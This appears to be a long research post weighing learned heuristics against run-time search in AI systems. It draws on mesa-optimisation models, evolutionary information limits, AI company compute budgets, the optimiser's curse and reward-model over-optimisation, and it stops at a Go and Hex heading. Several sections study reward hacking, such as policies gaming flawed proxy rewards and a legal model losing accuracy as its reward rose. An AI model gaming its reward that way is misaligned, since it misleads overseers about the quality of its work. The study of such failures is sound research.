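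Gwern's argument survives because a small advantage can decide a contest. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of about 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading program in 2016. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% in a single game. Ignoring draws, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Gwern also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who similarly argues that robots would only need "imperfect heuristics" better than the ones humans got from evolution to defeat humanity.

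Aaronson's phrase is a reminder that the advantage doesn't have to come from search. The same reasoning applies to a learned policy that beats a planner by a small margin. Gwern's argument removes a supposed ceiling on what both kinds of system can do, but it gives no reason to expect one to approach that level before the other.

### The premise that survives

One of the intractability argument's two premises about complexity was that finding the output that best serves an objective in a rich environment takes more computation than any real system has. This premise holds for exact answers and for answers guaranteed to be nearly best in every environment. It therefore rules out a planner that reliably finds the best output in all rich environments, including the unbounded direct optimiser of the older picture of AI.

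The other premise, that better algorithms can't avoid the heavy computation search needs because the problem itself requires it, is true only in a weaker form. No algorithm makes every hard planning problem easy, but pruning, sampling and learned value functions reduce the computation by enormous factors in particular cases. When the difficulty does come from the problem itself, it also limits what a heuristic can achieve, so the more firmly DragonGod attributes the computation to the problem, the less the argument favours one method over the other.

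The case for learned heuristics must therefore rest on the argument's other premises, which concern fixed budgets, the disadvantage of accepting any goal, and what the selection process favours. Vendrov's fixed-budget comparison, for example, would apply even if every planning problem were in P, because a polynomial-time search can still take far longer than evaluating a trained function.

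## How much compute and information the selecting process has

A selecting process, such as evolution or gradient descent, optimises a system, which may then optimise its own outputs by searching for good ones. In *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves*, DragonGod argues that the selecting process is so much better placed to choose things for their consequences that the system has little reason to do so itself.

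### Observing consequences instead of predicting them

DragonGod argues that the selecting process has the advantages of more computation, more time and an easier problem. The problem is easier because a system that picks an action for its consequences has to predict them before it acts, whereas a selecting process works from what happened. For example, evolution could select for wound care without predicting infections, because animals that neglected their wounds left fewer descendants.

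In DragonGod's example, a child stubs a toe, feels pain, and is more careful next time. Injuries affect how many descendants a person has, but a child could not work out this effect, since that would mean forecasting infections, lameness and marriage prospects decades ahead. Ancestors who felt pain avoided more injuries and raised more children, so the child inherits a heuristic that already reflects those effects.

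There is some evidence that people manage badly without this heuristic. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern retells the surgeon Paul Brand's account of gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure, built for people who had lost their sense of pain to leprosy or diabetes. The wearers ignored the devices' warnings of damage because stopping was inconvenient and the harm lay in the future. When the designers added electric shocks, some patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing and switched it on again. These people had the relevant information and still planned poorly. Gwern concludes that pain has to affect people's plans whether they want it to or not, because they plan too unreliably to have an off switch. Brand's account is anecdotal, but it fits DragonGod's argument well.

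People can still overrule pain for a good enough reason, such as a vaccination. The inherited heuristic limits their planning without replacing it.

A selecting process that relies on observation can use only information about the past. People can't smell or feel carbon monoxide, presumably because it killed too few of our ancestors for evolution to produce a warning. Only prediction can protect them in time, even though it is supposedly the harder problem. People who understand the gas can work out what it would do to them and buy a detector.

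The feedback is also very coarse. Gwern gives the example of a business whose only feedback is whether it eventually goes bankrupt. That is one bit of information for perhaps billions of decisions about whom to hire, what to stock and where to advertise. With thousands of companies, good decisions will become more common among the survivors, but the process is slow and very wasteful.

Gradient descent can make better use of an equally coarse signal. Gwern describes a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that learned the video game Pong using REINFORCE, the method that learns from wins and losses without looking ahead. The program treated every move in a won game as good and every move in a lost game as bad. These labels were often wrong for individual moves, but the errors averaged out over roughly 200,000 games, and the program became slightly better than the game's built-in player.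 Evolutionary methods, which don't trace the result back through the network, need 3 to 10 times as many samples as methods of this general kind, and the gap widens on harder problems.

A planner that learns a model of its environment can need far less experience. PILCO, which optimises its actions by running them through such a model, learned to balance a pole on a moving cart in as few as 10 attempts. Standard methods that adjust a policy directly can struggle to do it in 10,000. But PILCO needs too much computation to run on problems much more complex than this one. The selecting process therefore has an easier problem only in that it needs less computation per trial. It may need a thousand times as many trials, which is a serious disadvantage when each trial takes a lifetime or ends in bankruptcy.

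The slow process can get round this difficulty by selecting what the fast one aims for. In a DeepMind experiment that Gwern describes, 30 agents learned to play capture the flag in a version of Quake. Within each match, an agent learned from points for events such as capturing a flag. Between matches, a second process compared how often the agents won and replaced weak agents with altered copies of strong ones, which adjusted how much each kind of point was worth to them. Pain has a similar role in DragonGod's example. Evolution selects on descendants, who arrive too late for a child to learn anything from them, so the child learns from the immediate signal of pain.

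### Dividing optimisation between training and run time

If the selecting process has far more computation than the system, that seems a good reason to let it do the optimising, though not always a sufficient one. Hubinger and colleagues reasoned this way about many machine learning models of 2019, because developers spent vastly more computation on training them than on using them. The simple formal model in their paper shows when this reasoning fails.

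They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration, and they assume that any given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits. The bits can come from training or from search at run time. Let P be the number of bits that training can supply, which should be roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Producing a system whose search contributes x bits uses up f(x) of the training bits, and training divides the rest among the N situations. Each situation then receives

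(P − f(x)) / N + x

Each of the N situations gets only 1/N of the tuning, because a heuristic for one situation is useless in another. But the system can apply all of its search to whichever situation it is in.

Hubinger and colleagues don't specify f. Suppose that P is 1,000 and f(x) = e^(x/10) − 1, so that each extra bit of search takes more training to produce than the last. Strengthening the search is worthwhile until one more bit takes N bits of training, which happens at x = 10 ln(10N).

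| Kinds of situation (N) | Training bits spent on producing the search | Bits from search (x) | Bits of tuning per situation | Total per situation | Total with no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 23 | 991 | 1,014 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 99 | 46 | 90 | 136 | 100 |
| 100 | 999 | 69 | 0.01 | 69 | 10 |

Search adds 1.4% to what tuning alone would achieve when there is one kind of situation, and supplies a third of the total when there are ten. With a hundred, nearly all of the training goes into producing the search, and the system does about seven times as well as one that relies on tuning.

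DragonGod's point about computation amounts to saying that P is very large. In the model, if P rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000 while N stays at 100, the best amount of search is still 69 bits, but tuning now supplies 9,990 bits, so search contributes less than 1%. For search to dominate again, the number of situations would have to rise to about 100,000. Search is still useful when the selecting process is strong, but only as a minor supplement unless the environment is varied enough to match. The relevant quantity is P/N, the training available per kind of situation, which can't be worked out from the selecting process's total computation without also estimating the variety of situations.

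N is hard to estimate, and Hubinger and colleagues admit that it is vague, since environments can share their broad features and differ in every detail, or the reverse. They also assume that nothing learned in one situation helps in another, which favours search. If the 100 situations in the example fall into 5 groups, each of which needs only one policy, then N is effectively 5. Search then supplies 39 bits and tuning supplies 190, so the system is again mostly heuristic. Driving on two different roads takes much the same skill, so the effective N of the real world could be far smaller than the number of situations.

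The model also treats a bit from search as equal to a bit from training. DragonGod's argument about prediction challenges this, because training selects on real results while search selects on predicted ones. If only half of the bits from search improve the real outcome, the best choice of x is the same as if N had halved. With ten kinds of situation, x falls from 46 to 39. The change is modest because, in this example, search becomes much easier to produce at lower strengths. This result does not apply to a searcher whose predictions make real outcomes worse.

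Hubinger and colleagues describe their model as a toy with many questionable assumptions, and illustrate it with evolution. Plants follow policies tuned directly by evolution, which have to be simple because selection is spread over so many circumstances. Animals with nervous systems can work out some of their behaviour from their immediate circumstances. The example fits the model but doesn't separate search from learning, since a nervous system can do both.

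### Bits of selection per generation

One can try to estimate P for evolution. Commenters on DragonGod's argument gave estimates ranging from 1 to 75 bits for how much information selection adds to a species in each generation.

Selection provides one bit when it keeps the better half of the candidates, as when every couple has four children and the fitter two survive to reproduce. Choosing individuals could never provide 75 bits, because that would mean keeping one in about 38 sextillion. An estimate that high can only be right if selection also adds up small effects at many places in the genome.

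Population geneticists have studied how much information selection accumulates since at least 1961, when Motoo Kimura wrote about it. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) defines the information that selection has put into a population as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in bits, between two probability distributions. One describes how the population might turn out with selection, and the other how it might turn out with only chance and mutation. If selection completely determines n letters of a genome, the information comes to 2n bits, because each letter is one of four. Selection usually only makes a letter somewhat more likely, and a single bit can be spread over many such letters.

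They prove that the information gained in one generation is at most

k · N · C

where N is now the number of individuals in the population. C is a measure of how unequally they reproduce, and k is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual species in which selection acts on both parents. If half of the population leaves no offspring and the other half leaves twice the average, C is 1 bit. For a sexual population of 10,000 with only slight inequality, say a C of 0.001, the limit is 20 bits per generation.

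The limit grows with population size, so 75 bits is possible in principle. But selection may not reach the limit, which applies to the mix of genes in the whole population. Hledík and colleagues show that the information in a typical individual's genome can't exceed the population's and may be much lower, and the information in any observable trait can be lower still. They also find that selection gains the most bits for a given inequality in reproduction when it acts weakly on each of many places in the genome. This gives some support to the higher estimates over the simple picture of keeping the better half, but it doesn't establish a figure for any species.

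The exact number of bits that selection adds per generation matters less to the dispute about search than one might expect. The human and chimpanzee lineages split roughly 7 million years ago, or about 280,000 generations at 25 years each. Since then, selection would have added 35 kilobytes to the human lineage at 1 bit per generation, or 2.6 megabytes at 75 bits, which is about the size of one phone photo. That total must include everything selection has done to make humans behave differently from their last common ancestor with chimpanzees.

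Selection must also continue to act to preserve the information it has already stored, because mutations erode it. A species that depended on a long list of inherited rules would therefore need continued selection against errors in every one of them. Hledík and colleagues treat preserving information as a separate problem with its own requirements.

### What a narrow channel favours

The genome is small as well as slow to change. Its 3 billion letters could hold at most 6 billion bits, and Hledík and colleagues think it probably contains far less information than that. Specifying a human brain connection by connection would mean naming a target neuron for each of about 100 trillion connections. Naming one of some 86 billion neurons takes 36 bits, so the full list would need about 600,000 times as many bits as the genome could hold. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this constraint the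 genomic bottleneck in 2019, and it is why Vendrov made an exception for evolution in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*.

A bottleneck clearly favours something that can get information from its surroundings over a list of answers. An adult may know 30,000 words, for example, and a thousand years is enough to make a language nearly unreadable to its later speakers. In that time, which is 40 generations, selection adds 40 bits at the low estimate and 3,000 at the high one, too few to keep even a small dictionary up to date. Evolution passed on the ability to learn a vocabulary because it could not have passed on the vocabulary itself.

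Learning during a lifetime also avoids the bottleneck, but it does so by acquiring heuristics rather than by searching. A child who learns that a particular sound means "dog", for example, is not searching over plans. Gwern gives a machine-learning example in which a recurrent network faces a maze with a left arm and a right arm, and the reward switches sides from time to time. In principle, the best strategy involves weighing every possible sequence of future observations. But after training on many such mazes, the network may just count its recent failures and change sides when there have been enough of them. It then adapts to each new maze without comparing any plans.

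Inherited rules can also fit within a genome's limited capacity if they are compact. Spiders build elaborate webs without having seen one built. Their genome is too small to specify the position of every thread, but it evidently encodes a procedure for building suitable webs in corners of different shapes.

So a narrow channel favours short descriptions that generate a lot of behaviour, and a search procedure is only one of these. A narrow channel would favour search in particular if each problem also came up only once, because learning needs repetition. For example, a trapped climber who has to decide whether to cut off a hand will not get a second attempt.

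Gradient descent can use much more information. It sets each weight of a network directly, and in ordinary language-model training it receives a correct answer for every token (a word or part of a word). A model trained on 10 trillion tokens would receive 10 trillion bits even if each token supplied only one bit that the network could not already predict. That is more than 1,600 times the capacity of the human genome. With that much information, training has little need to compress a large set of heuristics into a short program.

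Training that rewards only the final result is different. Suppose a language model writes a million tokens while working on a programming task, and the program then passes or fails an automatic test. Training has used the compute needed to generate a million tokens, but it receives at most one bit of information from the test. Like evolution, this selecting process has a lot of compute but little information.

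Such training doesn't necessarily face a genomic bottleneck, which comes from the small size of the genome. A network has all its weights available, and many of them already hold what it learned from text. The shortage is instead in P. With so little information per task, training can't tune separate responses to thousands of kinds of programming problem. By the logic of Hubinger and colleagues' model, it should do better by strengthening habits that help with nearly all of them, such as testing a program before submitting it or trying a second approach when the first fails. Some of these habits amount to search. However, the prediction that training will favour general habits is an inference from a toy model, and the same shortage of information makes any complicated new habit slow to acquire.

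Hubinger and colleagues mention that AI development could acquire a bottleneck if an outer process selected the procedure that designs networks, instead of selecting the weights directly. The outer process would then have to find a single procedure suitable for every problem it was given. Evolution is in a similar position, since DNA determines the brain only indirectly.

### How AI companies divide their compute

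The premise that training gets vastly more computation than use dates from 2019, and DragonGod relied on a similar premise in 2023. Companies have since begun to run their models for much longer on each request, and recent accounts show how they divide their spending.

The best figures are for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and published its finances in October 2026 before a planned sale of shares. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At most 27% of this went on serving customers, down from 44% a year earlier. At least 66% went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude, and the rest went on free access for the public. The last two figures are estimates.

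The independent journalist Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 and described them in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). The OpenAI figures below come from Jacobs, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. They cover more than Anthropic's figures, because research and development includes salaries and the cost of revenue includes more than running models.

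| Company and period | Serving customers | Research, training and internal use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $2.65 billion | $7.81 billion | 2.9 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $7.50 billion | $19.18 billion | 2.6 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.02 billion | at least $1.20 billion | 1.2 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $2.38 billion | at least $5.93 billion | 2.5 |

Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on running its models, a ratio of 1.5. The estimate assumed revenue of $4.5 billion, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* gives $4.6 billion from the filing.

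In total, these companies spend between one and three times as much on developing models as on running them for customers, which is far less than "vastly more" implies. The figures also don't show a steady shift towards run time. Anthropic's spending on serving customers more than doubled in a year, but its spending on research grew about fivefold. The split partly reflects a shortage of compute, since Anthropic says demand for its models has consistently exceeded the compute available.

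Much research spending doesn't go into the models that customers use. According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went on experiments, and final training runs took up a small share of research compute at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. If final runs made up a fifth of Anthropic's research spending, they came to about $1.2 billion in the first half of 2026, half of what the company spent on serving customers. Research also involves less computation than the spending suggests, because chips sit idle more often between experiments than during a long training run.

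Experiments are a form of selection, since researchers keep the designs that perform well and drop the others, but whether to count them as part of the selecting process depends on the question. Most of what researchers learn from an experiment affects the next model through a limited number of decisions about its architecture, data and training method. These decisions convey much less information to the model than gradient descent does when it sets the weights. Selection through such decisions is the closest thing in current AI development to the indirect selection that Hubinger and colleagues describe.

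The old premise still holds by a very large margin for a single answer. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If a model needed that much training and uses 200 billion operations per token, a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, so training used as much computation as 2.5 trillion such answers. Even a million-token answer would use less than a billionth of the training computation.

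That comparison favours DragonGod, but it compares the training for every situation with the search in only one. It is fairer to compare the computation used for one answer with that answer's share of the training, as in Hubinger and colleagues' model. Suppose the language model has 900 million weekly users, the number OpenAI claims for ChatGPT, and each asks 20 questions a week. At 1,000 tokens per answer, the total computation used for answers would match that of the training run after about two years and eight months. At 10,000 tokens, it would do so after 14 weeks. From then on, the average answer would have used more computation at run time than its share of the training. Companies often replace a model within a year, so whether it reaches that point can depend on the length of its answers.

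Even so, compute used in training may improve answers by a very different amount from the same compute used at run time. Researchers have measured the trade-off between the two in Hex, but it may differ for language models. The accounts also don't separate direct from amortised optimisation. A company that trains a model on the best of many attempted answers records the search as training. Search likewise used nearly all of AlphaGo Zero's training compute. And a customer's request may use a lot of run-time compute without the model comparing any alternatives.

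## Whether a system can evaluate consequences well enough to search

Extra run-time computation improves an output only if the system can tell good candidates from bad ones. A chess program can determine from the rules who has won a game, and a program that searches for mathematical proofs can check each one exactly. In most complex environments, a system must rely on imperfect estimates, and the candidate with the highest estimate tends to be one it has overestimated. More computation does not fix this, because the largest overestimate among 1,000 candidates is usually bigger than the largest among ten.

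### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes how decision analysts who recommend the option with the highest estimated value tend to overestimate that option, even when their estimates are unbiased. In its simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the errors in the analyst's estimates are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the recommended option is worth 0.85 less than estimated, on average. With ten options, the average gap is 1.54.

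*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that, when estimates are unbiased, the option with the highest estimate is on average no better than its estimate. If i is that option and j is the truly best option, then i's estimate is at least as high as j's, and its true value is no higher. The overestimate of i (its estimate minus its true value) is therefore at least as large as that of j. Since j is the same option whatever the estimates turn out to be, its overestimate averages zero, so the average overestimate of i cannot be below zero.

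The disappointment is smaller when the options really differ. If they are worth −1, 0 and 1, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after finding an error in their simulation. Shared errors also do less harm. An oil company that overestimates the size of a field will overestimate every plan for developing it, but the same plan may still look best.

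Search is only useful if candidates differ in quality, so suppose that true quality V and error X are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The score V + X then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the top score averages 1.41 × 1.54, or about 2.2. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of a score is real. When both means are zero, it reduces to

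expected quality = score × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

With equal variances, the candidate is worth half its score.

| Candidates | Average top score | True quality of the chosen candidate | True quality if scores had no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

Search still helps here, but the actual gain is half the apparent gain. With error-free scores, the system could reach a quality of 2.3 by comparing fewer than 60 candidates instead of 1,000. A better evaluator can therefore help more than a much longer search.

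Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, in which the analyst combines each estimate with a prior expectation. In the example, this halves every score, which removes the disappointment but leaves the choice unchanged. The correction can change the choice when some scores are less reliable than others. A familiar candidate with a score of 2 and an error variance of 0.25 has an expected quality of 1.6, while an unfamiliar one with a score of 3 and an error variance of 3 has an expected quality of 0.75. Ben-Haim questions where the probabilities would come from. To search well, a system usually has to learn them from experience with similar candidates.

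### Heavy-tailed errors

Extreme errors are very rare under a normal distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors are heavy-tailed, more selection can fail to produce any true gain. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

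One of their theorems concerns a system that accepts only candidates whose score, the sum of quality V and error X, exceeds some threshold. If X is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, the average quality of accepted candidates falls back to the average of all candidates as the threshold rises. This happens because an extreme score is then almost always due to one extreme error, which is unrelated to quality. If the errors have a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, the average quality instead rises without limit.

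The gain can disappear. Suppose scores are exact, except that one candidate in 1,000 gets a huge score of random size, unrelated to its quality. Whenever the pool contains such a candidate, the system picks it, and that candidate's quality is 0 on average.

| Candidates | Chance that the pool contains a faulty score | Average true quality of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
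| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | about 0 |

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses several intermediate cases in which candidates' quality has an upper limit. With Laplace errors, whose tails fall off exactly exponentially, the benefit of more candidates levels off. If errors are largest for the worst candidates, even normally distributed errors can make the selected candidate worse than a random one. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also constructs a case in which maximising the score minimises the goal. The outcome can therefore depend on how errors vary with quality as well as on how heavy their tails are.

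It is less clear how often real evaluators have such errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which are networks trained to predict how much people would like a language model's answer. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors but doesn't prove them, and the researchers doubt that the errors are independent of quality. In public data covering 65 combinations of task and reward model, Gui and colleagues found that extra selection rarely made results worse, and did so only in code generation. But those data contained only 32 answers per question. The faulty scores in the table above would spoil about 3% of choices from 32 candidates, which is easy to miss, and 63% of choices from 1,000.

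### Rolling a world model forward

A planner has another source of error, because it scores a plan by its predicted consequences. Each prediction starts from the previous one, so mistakes in the world model accumulate. Suppose the model misplaces a robot's hand by ε at each step, always in the same direction, and the robot's dynamics multiply any existing error by L. After H steps the total error is

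ε (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1))

| Steps ahead | L = 0.8 | L = 1 | L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 mm | 10 mm | 26 mm |
| 20 | 4.9 mm | 20 mm | 187 mm |
| 50 | 5.0 mm | 50 mm | 45 m |

In the table, ε is 1 millimetre. The first column describes systems like a marble in a bowl, which rolls to the bottom wherever it starts, and the last describes systems like a pole balanced on its end.

In practice ε also grows. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that imagined trajectories become less realistic as they move away from states the model has seen. Search makes this worse because the optimiser's curse then applies to whole plans. A planner that compares thousands of plans will tend to choose one that looks good only because the model is wrong about it.

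Some systems have L above 1 even when the model is perfect. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once they are 100 times as large as the initial measurement errors, then it is useful for about 13 days. Each tenfold improvement in the accuracy of the instruments would add less than seven days. Once a computer can run the model accurately, a faster one would not extend the forecast, because the remaining error comes from measurements of the present state of the atmosphere.

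Chaos also limits heuristics, since no policy can choose an action for its effect on details that nobody can predict. But averages often remain predictable. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but someone planning an outdoor wedding there can still choose July over January. A planning system can also avoid relying on a long forecast by acting, observing what happened and planning again.

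### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy for compounding error is to look only a few steps ahead. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) tested this with a method that trains a policy on experience simulated by a learned model. The model was accurate enough for sequences of 200 steps, but shorter ones produced better policies, and single-step predictions were surprisingly hard to beat. At 500 steps, the model was too inaccurate for effective learning. These experiments used the model for training instead of run-time search, but a planner that rolls the same model forward is subject to the same errors.

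A short rollout misses late consequences. A value function at the last step can estimate them, but with errors of its own. The method also still needs real experience. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies trained this way often use 5 to 20 imagined steps for every real one, and the real steps limit the effect of the model's bias.

An ensemble is a set of models trained separately on the same task. When the models disagree about a plan, at least one of them is wrong, so the planner can avoid that plan or judge each plan by the worst outcome any model predicts. Five models take about five times the computation of one. Models trained on the same data also tend to share mistakes, and when they do, their agreement gives false confidence.

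Marking down uncertain candidates can also penalise new and better options, which are often unfamiliar. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which subtracts an uncertainty estimate from each answer's score, criticises an earlier approach for rejecting better answers that were only slightly unusual.

Replanning after each step prevents prediction errors from building up in the executed plan, because the planner starts again from what it observes. But a task of 100 steps takes 100 searches, and replanning cannot undo an irreversible first step or correct an error that recurs in every search. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated robot arm that replanned every five control steps. A trained policy proposed up to 75 short sequences of actions, and the system picked the one that scored best in a simulator with deliberate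 errors.

Over 60 tasks with faulty simulators, going from one candidate to 75 raised the share of attempts that the robot completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0% and lowered the share that violated safety rules from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an error-free simulator, the shares were 49.8% and 4.5%. Search therefore helped slightly on average. But on one task, which the researchers selected because it showed the problem clearly, completion fell from five out of ten attempts with five candidates to one out of ten with 75. The results were more troubling in a separate analysis of decisions made with noisy position estimates. When the planner considered only actions it predicted to be safe, it mistakenly chose 95 unsafe actions with five candidates and 161 with 75.

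The remaining remedy is to limit how far the system may depart from a trained policy, since the evaluator should be most reliable for outputs like those in its training data. The limit also rules out improvements that lie far from that policy. Developers who train language models against a reward model often add a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original policy. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked much like stopping training early and gave no better true quality at a given divergence, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings.

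The penalty can also fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original policy produces an answer with a mistaken score of a million once in a billion answers. A new policy that produces it once in 100,000 answers raises the average score by about 10, even though its divergence from the original is under 0.0001 and its answers are no better. Kwa and colleagues proved that such policies exist whenever the original policy's scores are heavy-tailed. Choosing the best of n samples is less prone to this failure. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, the average top score can't grow faster than a power of log n, although that doesn't guarantee better answers.

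A system can also choose at random among the high-scoring options, so that one overestimated score matters less. In Khattar and colleagues' experiments, this raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm responded too weakly, but only from 44.5% to 45.8% when object positions were noisy. The right amount of randomness differed between the two conditions. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a way to calculate it, but the calculation needs a sample of true rewards, which the system lacks.

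### Over-optimisation of learned reward models

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements of how selection against a reward model goes wrong. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in sufficient numbers, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

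They compared two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n, a language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores train the language model itself. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold scores fitted these curves:

best-of-n: R = d (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d)

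The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With illustrative values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the first curve gives:

| Answers compared (n) | d | True gain (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to n = 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. Independent normal errors would only shrink the gain, so they could not have produced the decline. The researchers attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy that has learned that longer answers are better may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Larger proxies were more robust, and more training data also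 helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their theoretical model, the qualities of possible answers follow independent normal distributions with standard deviation σ, and the evaluator learns about them from M comparisons. If the system may depart from its original policy by a divergence of at most K, the true gain is at most

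σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. More search raises K, but once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further search cannot raise the limit, because the comparisons contain too little information to identify better answers.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on M, the number of comparisons, using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 test questions. The highest true gain grew roughly with the square root of log M. If it is proportional to that quantity, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only 41%. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact formula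 is less certain than the slow growth. The prediction has not yet been tested with human preferences or by training a policy, and both sets of experiments use a reward model's scores as the truth.

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a similar problem in mathematics, where answers are easier to check. Search guided by a learned verifier lost its advantage over plain repeated sampling as the number of samples grew. The loss was greater on difficult and unfamiliar problems, where search ought to be most useful.

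### How learned policies inherit errors

A defender of search can reply that learned policies also need a training signal, which may be just as faulty. The reinforcement-learning runs of Gao and colleagues support this. The trained policies also over-optimised the proxy, and the relation between proxy score and true quality looked similar for search and reinforcement learning, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality rises and then falls in a similar way when policies are trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

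*Better Call Reward* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model for legal reasoning on a flawed proxy reward. As the proxy reward rose, accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. The model went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on four. Its answers also grew longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. Even if the model were run without search, its answers would still reflect the flawed reward it was trained on.

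The same errors reach the two kinds of system at different times:

| Error | Search at run time | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reward model | Affects each choice, often more as the system compares more candidates | Enters during training, often more as training continues, and then stays in the weights |
| Faulty world model | Affects each prediction | Enters only if the policy trained on imagined experience |
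| Random noise in scores | Favours candidates with lucky scores | Largely averages out over many training examples |
| Unfamiliar situation | The model and the evaluator may both be wrong | The fitted function may extend badly |

Learned policies have their clearest advantage when scoring errors are random. In the example with equal variances, half of a high score was error. If training in effect averages 100 independent scores for each kind of output, the error variance falls from 1 to 0.01 and 99% of the apparent gain is real. A searching system could also evaluate every candidate 100 times, but it would have to repeat that work for each decision. Averaging does not reduce systematic errors, such as a reward model's preference for long answers.

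A policy can avoid a faulty reward model if it is selected on its observed consequences or learns by imitation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) distinguishes objectives that score outcomes from objectives that score actions directly, as when a system learns to copy what people do. Pure imitation does not select for high scores, so the optimiser's curse does not arise. However, the policy inherits the mistakes of the people it copies and has no direct incentive to do better.

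Once someone discovers an error, it is easier to correct in a search system than in a trained policy. If comparing 1,000 candidates does worse than comparing 100, the operator can go back to 100 immediately, or replace the evaluator and keep the rest of the system. Correcting a policy usually means restoring an earlier version or training it again. Retraining the reward model on new judgements between rounds of policy training reduces over-optimisation, but in the simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

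## Games and control: the same systems with and without search

Many trained programs can either run a search guided by their networks or skip the search and play the move that the policy network rates highest. The difference in performance shows how much run-time search adds to those particular heuristics. It doesn't include the effect of any search used in training.

For two-player games, researchers usually give the difference in Elo points. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

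1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Elo leads of 100, 200 and 400 points correspond to expected scores of 64%, 76% and 91%. Ratings from different pools of opponents are not comparable, so only differences within one pool are useful here.

### Go and Hex

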